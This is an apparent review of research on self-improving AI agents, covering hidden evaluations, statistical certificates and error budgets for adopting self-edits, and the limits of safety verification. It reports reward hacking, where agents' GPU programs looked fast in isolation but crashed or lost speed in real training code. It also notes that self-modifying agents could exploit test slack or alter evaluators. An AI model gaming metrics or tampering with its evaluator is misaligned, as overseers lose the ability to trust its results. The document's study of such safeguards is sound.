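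*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes **AIDE²**, a Weco AI system that uses a hidden evaluation to decide whether to keep a rewrite of an agent. The agent solves AI research problems, such as training a model to reach a high accuracy. It sees a public score while it works on a problem, but the system scores its submitted solution on private data. A rewritten agent replaces the current one if its average private score over all the problems is higher.

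The agent that solves the problems cannot see this evaluation, but the agent that proposes rewrites reads the grades of all earlier versions and can examine the output of their evaluations. The grade is therefore a selection score. Keeping it private still helped, because about a quarter of the graded rewrites that the system rejected had beaten the incumbent on the public score.

In the eight-day main run, the system made 99 proposals and adopted seven. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the rewrites, and Gemini 3 Flash powered the agents under test. The grade rose by 0.075 in total, or about 0.011 per adoption. Srikanth and colleagues treat losses of 0.004 to 0.007 as within the noise, so luck may have contributed a good deal to some adoptions. If each grade had a standard error of 0.01, for example, the best of a hundred equally good agents would appear to gain 0.025. Part of the rise may also come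 from a repair to the test, because the final version of the agent patched a scoring script that failed completely whenever a single test case failed. In two further runs, the system adopted two and four rewrites.

Four benchmarks that never influenced the run provide better evidence. The table compares the initial agent, the versions adopted at steps 47 and 85, and an agent that Weco's engineers developed over two years. The figures after ± are standard errors.

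| Benchmark | Tasks × runs | Initial | Step 47 | Step 85 | Engineers' agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (optimisation contests) | 10 × 10 | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench (machine learning contests) | 22 × 3 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench (research code) | 18 × 3 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
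| WeatherBench 2 (forecasting) | 1 × 3 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The final agent beats the initial one on all four tests, which is strong evidence that the search found real improvements. The last two adoptions, at steps 63 and 85, look less impressive. Both raised the hidden grade, but only ALE-Bench shows a clear gain after step 47. The large improvement in weather forecasting comes from a single task. The agents repeated this success across three runs, but those runs don't show how they would do on other physics problems.

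*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* avoids selection bias by adopting every edit that passes a few engineering checks, whatever its score. Each of the five rounds uses 60 new tasks, and the final tests use tasks that the search never ran. The final harness gained 5.3 points with GLM-5.3 and 5.0 with GPT-5.6 Sol, and three independent runs with GPT-5.6 Sol ended within one point of each other. The gain with GLM-5.3-Flash was 1.9 points, which could be chance, and with GPT-5.6 Luna the final harness scored below the initial one. Nothing stopped the system from keeping harmful changes, but a confirmation test could have rejected the final harness for Luna.

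### What transfer shows

Researchers often test the final agent with another model or on another benchmark. These tests rule out different explanations for a gain.

Retesting an agent with a different model removes the luck of the original runs, but not any overfitting to the test tasks. Zhang and colleagues ran their best SWE-bench agent with two other models on the same 200 tasks. With o3-mini, the score rose from 23 per cent for the initial agent to 33 per cent for the final one. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it rose from 19 to 59.5 per cent. These results show that the gain isn't tied to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They show much less about how the agent would do on other bugs, because edits that suit these 200 tasks could help any model that attempts them.

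The Polyglot agent transferred poorly to other models. It gained 16.5 points on the full benchmark with o3-mini, but only 1.3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.2 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each of the Claude gains is about three tasks out of 225, which is too small a difference to support Zhang and colleagues' claim that the improvements generalise across models.

A new benchmark is a stricter test because none of its tasks influenced the search. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about twice the initial agent's 14.2 per cent and almost as high as the agent that evolved on Polyglot. This is probably the best evidence that the Darwin Gödel Machine found generally useful changes. The agent that evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench, compared with the initial agent's 20 per cent. If this test also used 200 tasks, the difference is only nine tasks, which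 could be chance.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a search using only Polyglot's Python tasks. The resulting agent did slightly better on Python than the agent from the full search and worse on other languages, but it still clearly beat the initial agent on languages that weren't used in its search.

An average gain over several new benchmarks can come mostly from one of them. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses*, the GPT-5.6 Sol harness gained about 12.5 points on average over five benchmarks not used in the search. Most of this gain came from a document-search benchmark, and scores on the other four barely changed.

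Stronger models may also benefit less from the changes. Srikanth and colleagues ran their initial and final agents with three models. On ALE-Bench, the final agent beat the initial one with all three, and with Gemini 3 Flash it beat the initial agent running on the much more expensive Claude Fable 5. On MLE-Bench, there was no clear difference between the two agents with Fable 5.

A change that fails to transfer can still be useful. A team that uses o3-mini and has no plans to switch can benefit from an edit that helps only o3-mini. Transfer matters more if the team expects to change models soon, or if the benchmark differs from users' tasks.

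### What a clean score leaves out

Even a clean held-out score estimates only what the test measures. It can hide losses on retained tasks, and it excludes the cost of the search. Suppose the Darwin Gödel Machine's gain of 30 solved tasks per hundred carried over to real use, and each solved task was worth $20. The $22,000 search would pay for itself after about 3,700 tasks, before counting any increase in running costs. Zhang and colleagues report that their better agents cost more to run than the initial one, though some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones. AIDE² controls for running costs by giving every version the same budget for each problem, so an agent can't raise its score by spending more.

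Test conditions can create some of the gain. Robeyns and colleagues think SICA's five-minute limit lowered the initial scores, and they attribute much of the early improvement to changes that made file editing faster and the agent cheaper. A user who lets the agent work for an hour might benefit much less from these changes, even on the same bugs.

People also have to maintain the code. Srikanth and colleagues describe their discovered agents as complex and hard to interpret, and don't know which components improve performance and which are useless leftovers from earlier rewrites. Engineers who use such an agent in a product have to make its code work with the rest of the product.

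Some behaviour, such as reward hacking, needs a separate test. Reward hacking means raising a measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. Srikanth and colleagues tested for it in agents that wrote small programs for graphics processors and tried to make them fast in an isolated speed test. Srikanth and colleagues then put these programs into real training code, and counted a case as reward hacking if a program had appeared faster in isolation but then crashed or lost more than half of its speedup. The rate fell from 55 per cent of 38 cases for the initial agent to 32 per cent for the final one. The hidden grade didn't measure this behaviour, so the rate could have risen without affecting which rewrites the system adopted.

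## Statistical guarantees for a sequence of changes

A confirmation test that passes a useless change 5 per cent of the time is fairly safe if a team runs it once, but a self-modifying agent may need hundreds of such tests. If the team tests 20 useless changes once each, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 per cent, and the agent then builds its next changes on any that pass. The team therefore needs to set an error budget, which is the highest probability it will tolerate of adopting even one useless change over the agent's whole life, and divide it among the tests.

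### The Statistical Gödel Machine

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *SGM*, applied an error budget to self-modification, and they revised both the method and its evidence heavily in September 2026. Their Statistical Gödel Machine adopts a change only with a statistical certificate. In the revised version, each confirmation test has four steps:

1. The system picks a promising candidate on development data and freezes it, together with the incumbent and the rules of the test.
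2. It reserves part of the error budget for this test. It doesn't get this part back if the candidate fails.
3. It draws fresh tasks, runs both versions on each one, and records the paired results.
4. If the results amount to a certificate at the reserved error level, the candidate becomes the incumbent. Otherwise the incumbent stays.

In their experiments, the k-th confirmation test gets an error level of

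α_k = δ / (k × (k + 1))

where δ is the whole budget. With δ = 0.05, the first test may pass a useless change with probability 0.025, the second with 0.0083 and the tenth with 0.00045. Because 1 / (k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the levels add up to less than δ however many tests the system runs. Only confirmation tests count towards k, so an agent can try out a thousand ideas on development data without using any of the budget.

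One possible certificate is the coin-toss comparison from the coding agent's first benchmark, where the new search tool won seven of the eleven results that changed. The tool would have to win ten of the eleven to pass a first confirmation test. In a tenth test, even winning all eleven would not be enough, because luck alone produces that result once in 2,048 tries, or 0.049 per cent of the time, which is above the test's limit of 0.045 per cent.

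This comparison is valid only if the team fixes the number of tasks in advance. A team that checks after every batch and stops when the results look good has many chances to be misled by luck. An e-value, which measures evidence as winnings from a series of bets, allows the team to stop at any time. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) describes a simple version for language-model agents. The team starts with a stake of 1 and repeatedly bets half of its current stake that the next changed result will favour the candidate. A win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss halves it. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bets are at best fair, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The search tool's seven wins and four losses turn the stake of 1 into 1.07.

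### The false-adoption theorem

The main theorem about the Statistical Gödel Machine is that the probability of even one false adoption, over any number of tests, is at most δ. The proof is short:

1. Just before test k, the history of the run has fixed the candidate and the error level α_k.
2. If the candidate is a real improvement, adopting it can't be a false adoption. If it isn't, a valid certificate passes it with probability at most α_k. In both cases, given the history, the probability of a false adoption in this test is at most α_k.
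3. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Here that sum is at most α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + …, which never exceeds δ.

The tests don't have to be independent, so the agent can study all earlier results when it designs the next candidate. If the utility function stays the same and the system installs exactly the version it tested, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every new incumbent is better than the one before.

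The theorem has three main assumptions. One is that the utility function stays fixed. The certificate covers only what this function measures. If the function counts solved bugs and ignores running costs, the system could certify the edit that solved six more bugs per hundred even though it lost money.

The guarantee also requires valid sampling. The system may reuse the same pool of tasks if it makes new random draws after freezing each candidate. The certificate then covers only performance on that pool, and an agent that gradually learns the pool may improve there and nowhere else. The guarantee fails if someone picks the candidate after seeing the draws or drops tasks because of how a version performed on them.

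Finally, the agent must be unable to change the evaluator. Wu and colleagues point out that error-budget accounting cannot correct for a badly chosen objective, contaminated test data or an altered evaluator.

The theorem limits how often false adoptions happen, but not how much damage each can do. Adopting a change that has no effect counts as the same kind of error as adopting a disastrous one.

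### Results with certificates

Wu and colleagues first tested the method on a problem small enough for them to know every true utility. A program estimates the areas under 36 curves by dividing each into strips, and the only part of itself it can change is the number of strips, which has seven possible settings. Its utility is the share of areas it estimates to within a given tolerance. They simulated 2,000 runs for each tolerance and compared three rules for adopting changes: adopt them after a quick screening, require a confirmation test at the 5 per cent level each time, or use the full error budget.

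| Tolerance | Rule | Runs with a false adoption | Final utility | Paired evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Screening alone | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| 0.001 | Confirmation at 5% per test | 0 | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| 0.001 | Error budget | 0 | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| 0.0001 | Screening alone | 0 | 61.0% | 320 |
| 0.0001 | Confirmation at 5% per test | 0 | 61.0% | 859 |
| 0.0001 | Error budget | 0 | 61.0% | 1,021 |

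At the looser tolerance, certificates prevented many bad adoptions. There were no false adoptions in 2,000 runs, though the true rate could still be as high as about 0.19 per cent. But the error budget took about 8.9 times as many evaluations as screening and raised final utility by less than two points, presumably because later changes repaired most of the damage from bad ones. Confirmation at 5 per cent per test did as well with fewer evaluations. At the stricter tolerance, screening made no mistakes, so the extra evaluations had no benefit.

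A separate simulation with 40 rounds per run measured the effect of the budget on a mix of helpful, useless and harmful proposed changes. With the budget, 0.15 to 0.2 per cent of runs had a false adoption, compared with 3.35 to 3.95 per cent when each test had a 5 per cent level. Nearly all of the prevented errors were adoptions of changes with no effect. But the system also missed more improvements with the budget and ended with lower utility in all four settings. When the largest available gains were small, it adopted 0.32 useful changes per run instead of 1.30. The budget is therefore a poor choice for an agent that can keep useless changes without any disadvantage. It makes more sense if every adoption has a drawback that the utility function leaves out, such as more code for people to maintain.

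ZayxShawn also tests each candidate at the 5 per cent level without an overall budget. His agents are small language models (0.5 to 3 billion parameters) that edit their own prompts for school mathematics. When he included one real improvement among the proposals, a simple rule of adopting every candidate with a higher score led to false adoptions in 30 to 42 per cent of cases. The betting test adopted only the real improvement in all five runs for each model. When no real gain was available, the simple rule made 13 to 21 adoptions per run and lowered the weakest model's accuracy by 4.9 points. However, the betting test's guarantee applies to each candidate separately, so a hundred useless candidates could lead to five false adoptions on average. The experiments also reuse the same 40 development problems in every round, and the theory doesn't cover how this affects later candidates.

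For a test on a real learning system, Wu and colleagues trained an image classifier on ImageNet-100, a collection of photographs in 100 categories. They made three copies of the trained model and trained each for another 20 passes through the data at a different learning rate. The copy that did best on the development data became the candidate in a confirmation test, which used 25,000 random draws from a pool of 49,968 images. Only the candidate was right on 3,941 draws, and only the incumbent was right on 954. The candidate's accuracy was therefore 11.9 percentage points higher, and the system adopted it.

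In the next round, the best copy gained 0.4 points on the development data, but the confirmation test split 401 to 405, so the system rejected the copy and kept the model it had already adopted. In a final audit on 12,804 other images, the original model scored 65.4 per cent, the adopted model 77.35 per cent and the rejected copy 77.39 per cent, so rejecting the second change lost only 0.04 points.

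The gain from an adopted change depends on the alternative it is compared with. One of the three copies had kept the old learning rate, and it scored 68.8 per cent in the audit. Of the 12-point gain over the original model, about 3.4 points therefore came from the additional training and 8.6 from the lower rate. The certificate covers only the total gain because it is based on a comparison between the candidate and the original model.

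The experiment shows that the procedure works from start to finish, but not that the error budget was needed, because both decisions would have been the same at a 5 per cent level per test. The certificate also concerns only the fixed pool of images. Each confirmation took about half a minute of computing, and in about another half-minute both models could have classified the entire pool, which would have settled the comparison exactly.

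The 2025 version reported more successes, mainly a certified gain of 5.5 points on CIFAR-100, another image benchmark. In the revision, Wu and colleagues say that this figure used a different baseline and that the properly paired gain was 1.5 points. They no longer count gains on CIFAR-10 and on a simulated moon landing as certified, because the published bounds don't support them. They also treat a 40-round ImageNet-100 run with two adoptions as exploratory. The CIFAR-10 gain was about 2.2 points over 30 paired training runs. If the difference in a pair can lie anywhere between −100 and 100 points, a standard bound at the 10 per cent level subtracts 39 points from the average of 30 pairs, so a gain of that size could not be certified this way.

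### How many tasks a certificate takes

Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of this kind for any results that stay within a fixed range. If each paired difference lies between −1 and 1, the following number of pairs is enough to certify a true gain g:

n = 2 × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))² / g²

Here ln is the natural logarithm, α is the error level of the test, and β is the chance of missing the gain. The first square root accounts for the risk that a useless candidate passes the test by chance, and the second for the risk that a good one fails it by chance.

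Suppose the true gain is 2 points and the team wants an 80 per cent chance of certifying it (80 per cent power). Then g = 0.02 and β = 0.2. For the first test, α = 0.025, the square roots are 1.92 and 1.27, and n = 2 × 3.19² / 0.0004, or about 51,000 pairs. For the tenth test, the first square root rises to 2.77 and n rises to about 82,000 pairs.

These numbers are sufficient for a single test, but not always necessary. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst possible spread of results, but two versions of an agent usually agree on most tasks. In the coding agent's benchmark, 22 per cent of results changed. If that share holds, a test that counts only the changed results, like the coin-toss comparison, needs far fewer pairs.

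| Test number | Error level | Pairs by Hoeffding | Pairs if 22% of results change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 51,000 | 4,300 |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 82,000 | 9,500 |
| 100 | 0.000005 | 113,000 | 15,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.00000005 | 144,000 | 21,000 |

The number of pairs required grows slowly with the number of tests. By Hoeffding's inequality, the thousandth test needs less than three times as many pairs as the first. The size of the gain matters much more, because detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many pairs. Once an agent has made its large improvements and finds only small ones, it will therefore struggle to certify the small ones even with a large budget.

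SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks. By Hoeffding's inequality, a first test on all of them has 80 per cent power only for gains of at least 20 points, and a tenth test only for gains of at least 26. If 22 per cent of results change, these minimum gains fall to about 6 and 9 points. All these figures assume 500 fresh tasks for every test. If a team instead divides the 500 tasks equally among ten tests, about eleven of the 50 results in each test change. The candidate then can't pass the tenth test even if all eleven changes are improvements.

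Evaluations also cost money. SICA cost an average of $2.03 per problem, so running both versions on 4,300 tasks would cost about $17,500. If a solved bug is worth $20, a gain of 2 percentage points is worth 40 cents per task, and it would take about 44,000 tasks to recover the cost of the first test alone.

### Small losses that add up

Medical regulators faced a similar problem before developers of language-model agents did. The US Food and Drug Administration used to approve only "locked" medical software, whose algorithms do not change after approval. In 2019 it proposed letting manufacturers install updates under rules agreed in advance. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies what such rules should be.

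Their main worry is bio-creep, a term from drug trials. Regulators often accept a new drug if it is not much worse than the current one. If each new drug is compared only with the last, quality can decline step by step while every approval looks reasonable. In one of their simulations, a diagnostic program has two scores, the share of sick patients it detects and the share of healthy patients it clears. A new version may be up to 5 points worse on one score if it is better on the other. Each proposed version meets this rule because it is 2.5 points worse on one score and 1.25 points better on the other, but the score that gets worse alternates. Every two updates therefore lower both scores by 1.25 points, and twenty updates would lower both by 12.5 points.

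Feng and colleagues prevent this by comparing each candidate with every version approved so far. The Statistical Gödel Machine instead uses a single utility function and requires each change to produce a gain above zero, so a chain of real improvements can't end below its starting point. A rule that tolerates small losses doesn't guarantee this.

The medical study also addresses alpha-death, the statistical term for running out of error budget. If a limit on errors covers the program's whole life, every test uses up some of the budget and nothing restores it, so later tests have little chance of approving anything. One of the study's policies therefore limits the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window. In the simulations the limit is 0.2 within 15 time steps, and a test's share of the budget becomes available again once the test leaves the window. This policy lets updates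 continue indefinitely, but errors can keep accumulating, and the limit allows about two bad approvals over 150 steps. Another policy restores some of the budget whenever a version proves better than the previous benchmark.

Strict rules have a drawback here as well. When the proposed versions alternated between better and worse, comparing each one only with the latest approved version gave the best average performance, because those tests could use a higher error level.

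All of these guarantees assume that the patient population stays the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, a follow-up from 2020, says that such online testing controls the error rate only if all the data come from the same distribution. The mix of bugs that users bring to the coding agent will change over the years, so a certificate based on an earlier mix may no longer hold.

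*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes a system that tries to account for edits that alter their own test conditions. The system runs the incumbent and the candidate on the same tasks and calculates a lower bound on the gain at the current error level. It then subtracts a penalty for the shift in conditions that the edit may cause, which grows with the difference between the two versions' results. It adopts the edit only if the remainder is above a small negative tolerance. Because of this tolerance, small losses could accumulate, as they do in bio-creep.

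Sengupta says that the parts of this design come from published results but that nobody has proved the combination safe. An agent that writes its own proposals may learn to exploit whatever slack the test leaves, and the penalty is reliable only if someone knows how strongly edits affect the task mix. He left this gate out of his live experiments because it took too long to run. In single runs on 52 SWE-bench tasks, other parts of the system raised the number of tasks solved from 24 to 28 for one strong model and from 29 to 34 for another, but these gains are not evidence that the gate works.

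### Requiring gains to cover possible losses

Cai and colleagues base their adoption rule on the split between failed and retained tasks. A candidate must pass two thresholds. Its contribution from failed tasks (the incumbent's failure rate Z times the average gain on failed tasks) must be at least τ. The average size of the change on retained tasks, counting gains and losses alike, must be at most d. The rule treats the whole of d as a possible loss, so it also requires

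τ − ε_L − (1 − Z + ε_Z) × (d + ε_D) > 0

where the three ε terms allow for errors in measuring the contribution from failed tasks, the failure rate and the change on retained tasks. The left side is a lower bound on the gain in expected reward.

The candidate that fixed 10 of the coding agent's 50 failures and broke 4 of its 50 successes has a contribution of 0.10 and a retained-task change of 0.08. Suppose τ is 0.10, d is 0.08, and each allowance is 0.02. The guaranteed gain is then 0.10 − 0.02 − 0.52 × 0.10 = 0.028, so the rule accepts the candidate and guarantees 2.8 points of its 6-point gain. If each allowance were 0.05, the guaranteed gain would be slightly negative, and the rule would reject the candidate.

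Cai and colleagues use an error budget over many steps, as Wu and colleagues do. If the error probabilities of all steps add up to at most 5 per cent, then with 95 per cent probability the total gain is at least the sum of the guaranteed gains. When the users' task mix drifts, Cai and colleagues subtract the accumulated drift from this sum.

The rule implies a performance ceiling. A candidate's gain on failed tasks cannot exceed the incumbent's distance from a perfect score, which shrinks as the agent improves. Once this distance is smaller than the loss assumed on retained tasks, no candidate can pass. Suppose each task is either solved or not, and d is 0.08. An agent that solves a share J of its tasks can gain at most 1 − J, and this gain must cover a possible loss of 0.08 × J, so no change can pass once J reaches 92.6 per cent. If the allowances for measurement error add up to 4 points,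 the ceiling is 88.9 per cent.

This ceiling comes from the rule, not the agent. An agent that solves 95 per cent of its tasks might still find an edit that fixes half of its remaining failures and breaks nothing, a gain of 2.5 points. Cai and colleagues therefore propose another rule that subtracts each candidate's measured losses, plus an allowance for error, instead of the full cap. This rule can accept the edit if the total allowance is below 2.5 points.

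Near a perfect score, even the better rule needs a lot of data because the possible gains are so small. In the case they analyse, the number of tasks and the number of runs per task that suffice for their rule each grow roughly with the square of 1/u, where u is the remaining distance to a perfect score, so the total number of runs grows roughly with the fourth power of 1/u. They also prove that any procedure that limits false approvals to one in eight and accepts a real improvement at least half the time needs, in the worst case, an average of at least Z / (10u) candidate runs. This minimum is only two runs when Z = 0.2 and u = 0.01, but it doubles each time u halves, so no such procedure can keep the required number of runs from growing.

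A small experiment shows that such a rule can miss many good candidates. Cai and colleagues generated 288 edits to an agent that solves data-science problems from the DS-1000 benchmark and validated them on 48 tasks at a time. Only two edits passed. On separate audit tasks, between 26 and 39 per cent of the edits, depending on how the system generated them, met the target of a failed-task contribution of at least 5 points and a retained-task change of at most 50. This target is loose enough that an edit can meet it while making the agent worse overall. But for one rejected edit, additional runs supported a gain of at least 5.6 points on the audit tasks. In validation, its estimated contribution had been 14.6 points, but the lower bound was 3.8, below the 5-point target.

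### Bounded risk and unlimited improvement

A system that rejects every change never makes a false adoption, but it also never improves. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that no decision procedure that always halts can accept every improvement and reject every non-improvement when behaviour is unbounded and proposals can refer to the procedure itself. Bounded tests remove this obstacle, but they are only a proxy for the real objective. For statistical certificates, a more practical question is whether a system with a finite error budget can keep improving.

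Wu and colleagues calculated how quickly their test loses power. In their example, a candidate beats the incumbent in 55 per cent of comparisons, and each test can use at most 512 comparisons. The last column gives the highest power any test could have under these conditions.

| Test | Error level | Power of their test | Highest possible power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a budget | 0.05 | 28.7% | 73.3% |
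| 1st | 0.025 | 23.6% | 62.0% |
| 2nd | 0.0083 | 15.1% | 44.8% |
| 10th | 0.00045 | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| 40th | 0.00003 | 1.0% | 4.0% |

Part of the loss comes from the choice of test, which bets 20 per cent of its stake each time. That is too much for an advantage this small, so the stake tends to shrink slightly even though the candidate is better. Even a perfect test would miss the improvement 96 per cent of the time by the fortieth attempt.

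They also prove that, under certain conditions, adoptions must eventually stop. Suppose the error levels add up to at most δ, and no set of results in any test is more than C times as likely with the real candidate as with a useless one. A real improvement then passes test k with probability at most C × α_k, so the expected number of adoptions over an infinite run is at most C × δ. For tests with at most N win-or-lose comparisons, C can be as large as 2^N. With ten comparisons per test and δ = 0.05, the expected total is at most about 51 adoptions. With 512 comparisons, the bound is too large to help predict when adoptions will stop in practice.

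The result assumes a fixed limit on the evidence in each test. If later tests use more data, C grows and the conclusion no longer follows. The sample-size table suggests that modest growth is enough if the gains don't shrink. A team can also start a new budget whenever the old one runs low, but each new budget adds to the lifetime risk.

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) reaches a similar result for a gate that classifies changes as safe or unsafe. Over an endless series of changes, Scrivens wants the probabilities of accepting an unsafe change to have a finite sum, which bounds the risk, and the probabilities of accepting a safe change to have an infinite sum, so that accepted changes never run out. The paper proves that no classifier can meet both requirements if safe and unsafe changes overlap in the features it uses and its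 error rate falls at least as fast as 1/n^p for some p above 1.

The proof uses Hölder's inequality, a standard inequality about integrals, to show that at each step

P(accept a safe change) ≤ C × P(accept an unsafe change)^b

where C and b depend on how much the two groups overlap, and b is below 1. If the error rate falls like 1/n², for example, the acceptance rate for safe changes falls at least as fast as 1/n^(2b). When b is above one half, these rates have a finite sum. Scrivens assumes that the overlap is limited enough to allow a suitable b.

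The theorem has an exception for error rates that fall more slowly, such as 1/(n × ln² n). Their sum is still finite, but b can no longer make the acceptance rates shrink fast enough, so a classifier might satisfy both conditions. Sengupta's error budget follows a schedule of this kind. For these cases, Scrivens gives a limit that holds for any finite number of changes. In his example, with a million changes and an expected total of one unsafe acceptance, the best classifier accepts about 87 safe changes, while a verifier that can prove half of the safe changes safe accepts about 500,000.

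The figure of 87 assumes that the features of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves only one standard deviation apart. If the curves overlap only because the test is noisy, more data per candidate will reduce the overlap. Four times as much data puts the curves two standard deviations apart and raises the limit to about 2,900, and 25 times as much raises it to nearly 600,000. The limit is therefore severe for a gate that judges quickly from fixed features, but much less so for one that can keep testing. Further tests can't help if safe and unsafe changes behave identically on every available task. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) derives a separate limit from the range of predictors that an agent can reach by modifying itself.

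Scrivens suggests replacing the classifier with a verifier that accepts a change only if it can prove the change is safe. His simplest verifier calculates how far a system's parameters can move before its behaviour could become unsafe, and accepts any change within that distance. On GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, it accepted about 35 per cent of safe changes and no unsafe ones, provided the estimated limits on the model's sensitivity are correct. But his measure of utility counts all accepted safe changes, even useless ones. A team would still need evidence about performance to show that a change improves the agent, and the same sample size requirements would apply.

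## Effects on later improvement that a present score misses

A confirmation test measures how well a candidate solves tasks now. If the candidate will go on to modify itself, its net utility also depends on how good its later versions become. Suppose an edit makes the coding agent keep detailed records of why its fixes fail. Writing them takes time, so the agent solves 48 bugs per hundred instead of 50. But the records help it find better edits, so it solves 2 more bugs per hundred after each later round instead of 1 more. After two rounds, both versions solve 52, and after that the version with the records is ahead.

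### Judging an agent by its descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, call an agent's ability to produce better later versions its metaproductivity. They treat self-modification as the growth of a tree. The initial agent is the root, and each edit adds the modified agent as a child of the agent that wrote it. An agent and all its descendants form a clade, a term they take from the biologist Julian Huxley. The clade metaproductivity (CMP) of an agent a is

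CMP(a) = E[ U(the agent selected from a's clade when the search ends) ]

where U is the share of tasks solved. CMP depends on how the search proceeds and on how much budget remains. If an agent has no descendants and no budget is left for further edits, its CMP is just its own utility.

Nobody can observe CMP while the search is running. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) therefore estimates it by pooling test results:

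estimated CMP(a) = tests passed in a's clade / tests run in a's clade

Suppose the coding agent's tree contains two branches with these results:

| Agent | Own result | First child | Second child | Whole clade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 of 60 | 24 of 60 | 24 of 60 | 78 of 180 (43%) |
| B | 24 of 60 | 33 of 60 | 36 of 60 | 93 of 180 (52%) |

A's own score is higher than B's, but B has the higher estimate as a starting point for further edits. B's second child has an even higher estimate, 60 per cent, because it has no descendants and its estimate depends only on its own score.

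HGM chooses which agent to modify by Thompson sampling. It draws a random value for each agent from a distribution based on the passes and failures of the agent's clade, then modifies the agent with the highest draw. The distribution is wide for a clade with few tests, so HGM sometimes picks a little-tested agent over one with a higher estimate. As the budget runs down, HGM narrows all the distributions and more often picks the agents with the highest estimates.

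HGM chooses which agent to test next in a similar way, using each agent's own results, and tests one task at a time. SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine test every new agent on a batch of tasks straight away, and finish the batch even if the agent fails the first nine tasks. HGM creates a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents, which allows about 16 agents after 100 tests and 55 after 800.

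CMP is defined by the agent finally selected, ideally the best in the clade, but HGM estimates it with an average over the clade. HGM tests strong agents more often, which gives them more weight, but one excellent descendant among many poor ones still raises the average only a little. The estimate also can't identify a promising agent before it has children. HGM would rate the record-keeping agent by its own score of 48 per cent until it had tested some of that agent's descendants.

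### How well scores predict later productivity

Wang, Piękos and colleagues measured the mismatch between score and productivity by running three systems and examining the finished trees. For each agent with descendants, they took the highest success rate among those descendants. They then calculated how strongly this rate correlated with the quantity each system uses to judge agents. A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means none. The weighted figures give more influence to predictions based on more tests.

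| Predictor | SWE-bench subset, weighted | SWE-bench subset, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own score, in SICA | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Agent's own score, in the Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Clade estimate, in HGM | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

To avoid predicting a result from itself, they left the agent's own tests and the branch with the best descendant out of HGM's estimate.

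An agent's own score carries a little information about its descendants, and part of the mismatch comes from how productivity is measured. An agent's descendants include all its children's descendants, so its best descendant is always at least as good as any child's best descendant. The initial agent therefore has the highest productivity value in every tree, though its own score is usually among the lower ones. This weakens the correlation whether or not good coding agents are also good at editing themselves. Noise in the scores weakens it further. The figures also come from three different trees per benchmark, since each system ran its own search, and HGM's lead on the SWE-bench subset is small without the weighting.

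### Results and compute

All three systems started from the same agent and had 800 task evaluations. On a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 wrote the edits and GPT-5-mini solved the tasks. On Polyglot, one Qwen3-Coder model wrote the edits and another solved the tasks.

| System | SWE-bench subset | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
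| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

HGM solved 34 tasks on the SWE-bench subset and the Darwin Gödel Machine solved 32. HGM's lead on Polyglot may also be two tasks, since the percentages there all correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 59. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. SICA stopped making progress on SWE-bench after 360 evaluations because its inputs had become too long for the model.

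The saving in CPU-hours is much larger, but it doesn't show that choosing by clade is efficient. HGM also runs edits and tests in parallel, starting a new one whenever a processor is free. Because the experiments compare complete systems, they can't separate the effect of the clade estimate from that of better scheduling. CPU-hours also leave out the price of model calls, and all three systems had the same number of evaluations.

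HGM also chooses its final agent more cautiously than the other two. It calculates a range of plausible success rates for each agent and returns the agent with the highest value near the bottom of its range. For example, it would choose an agent that solved 40 of 60 tasks over one that solved 8 of 10. This reduces the risk of returning an agent that did well by luck.

A longer run gives better evidence that HGM finds real improvements. With 8,000 evaluations on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent. Wang, Piękos and colleagues then tested the result on SWE-bench Lite, a related set of 300 tasks. On the 207 that do not also appear in Verified, the score rose from 34.8 to 40.1 per cent, or by about eleven tasks. They describe the agent's design as human-level because, with GPT-5, it matched the best officially checked agent built by people, solving one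 task fewer on the 207 unseen tasks and one more on all 300.

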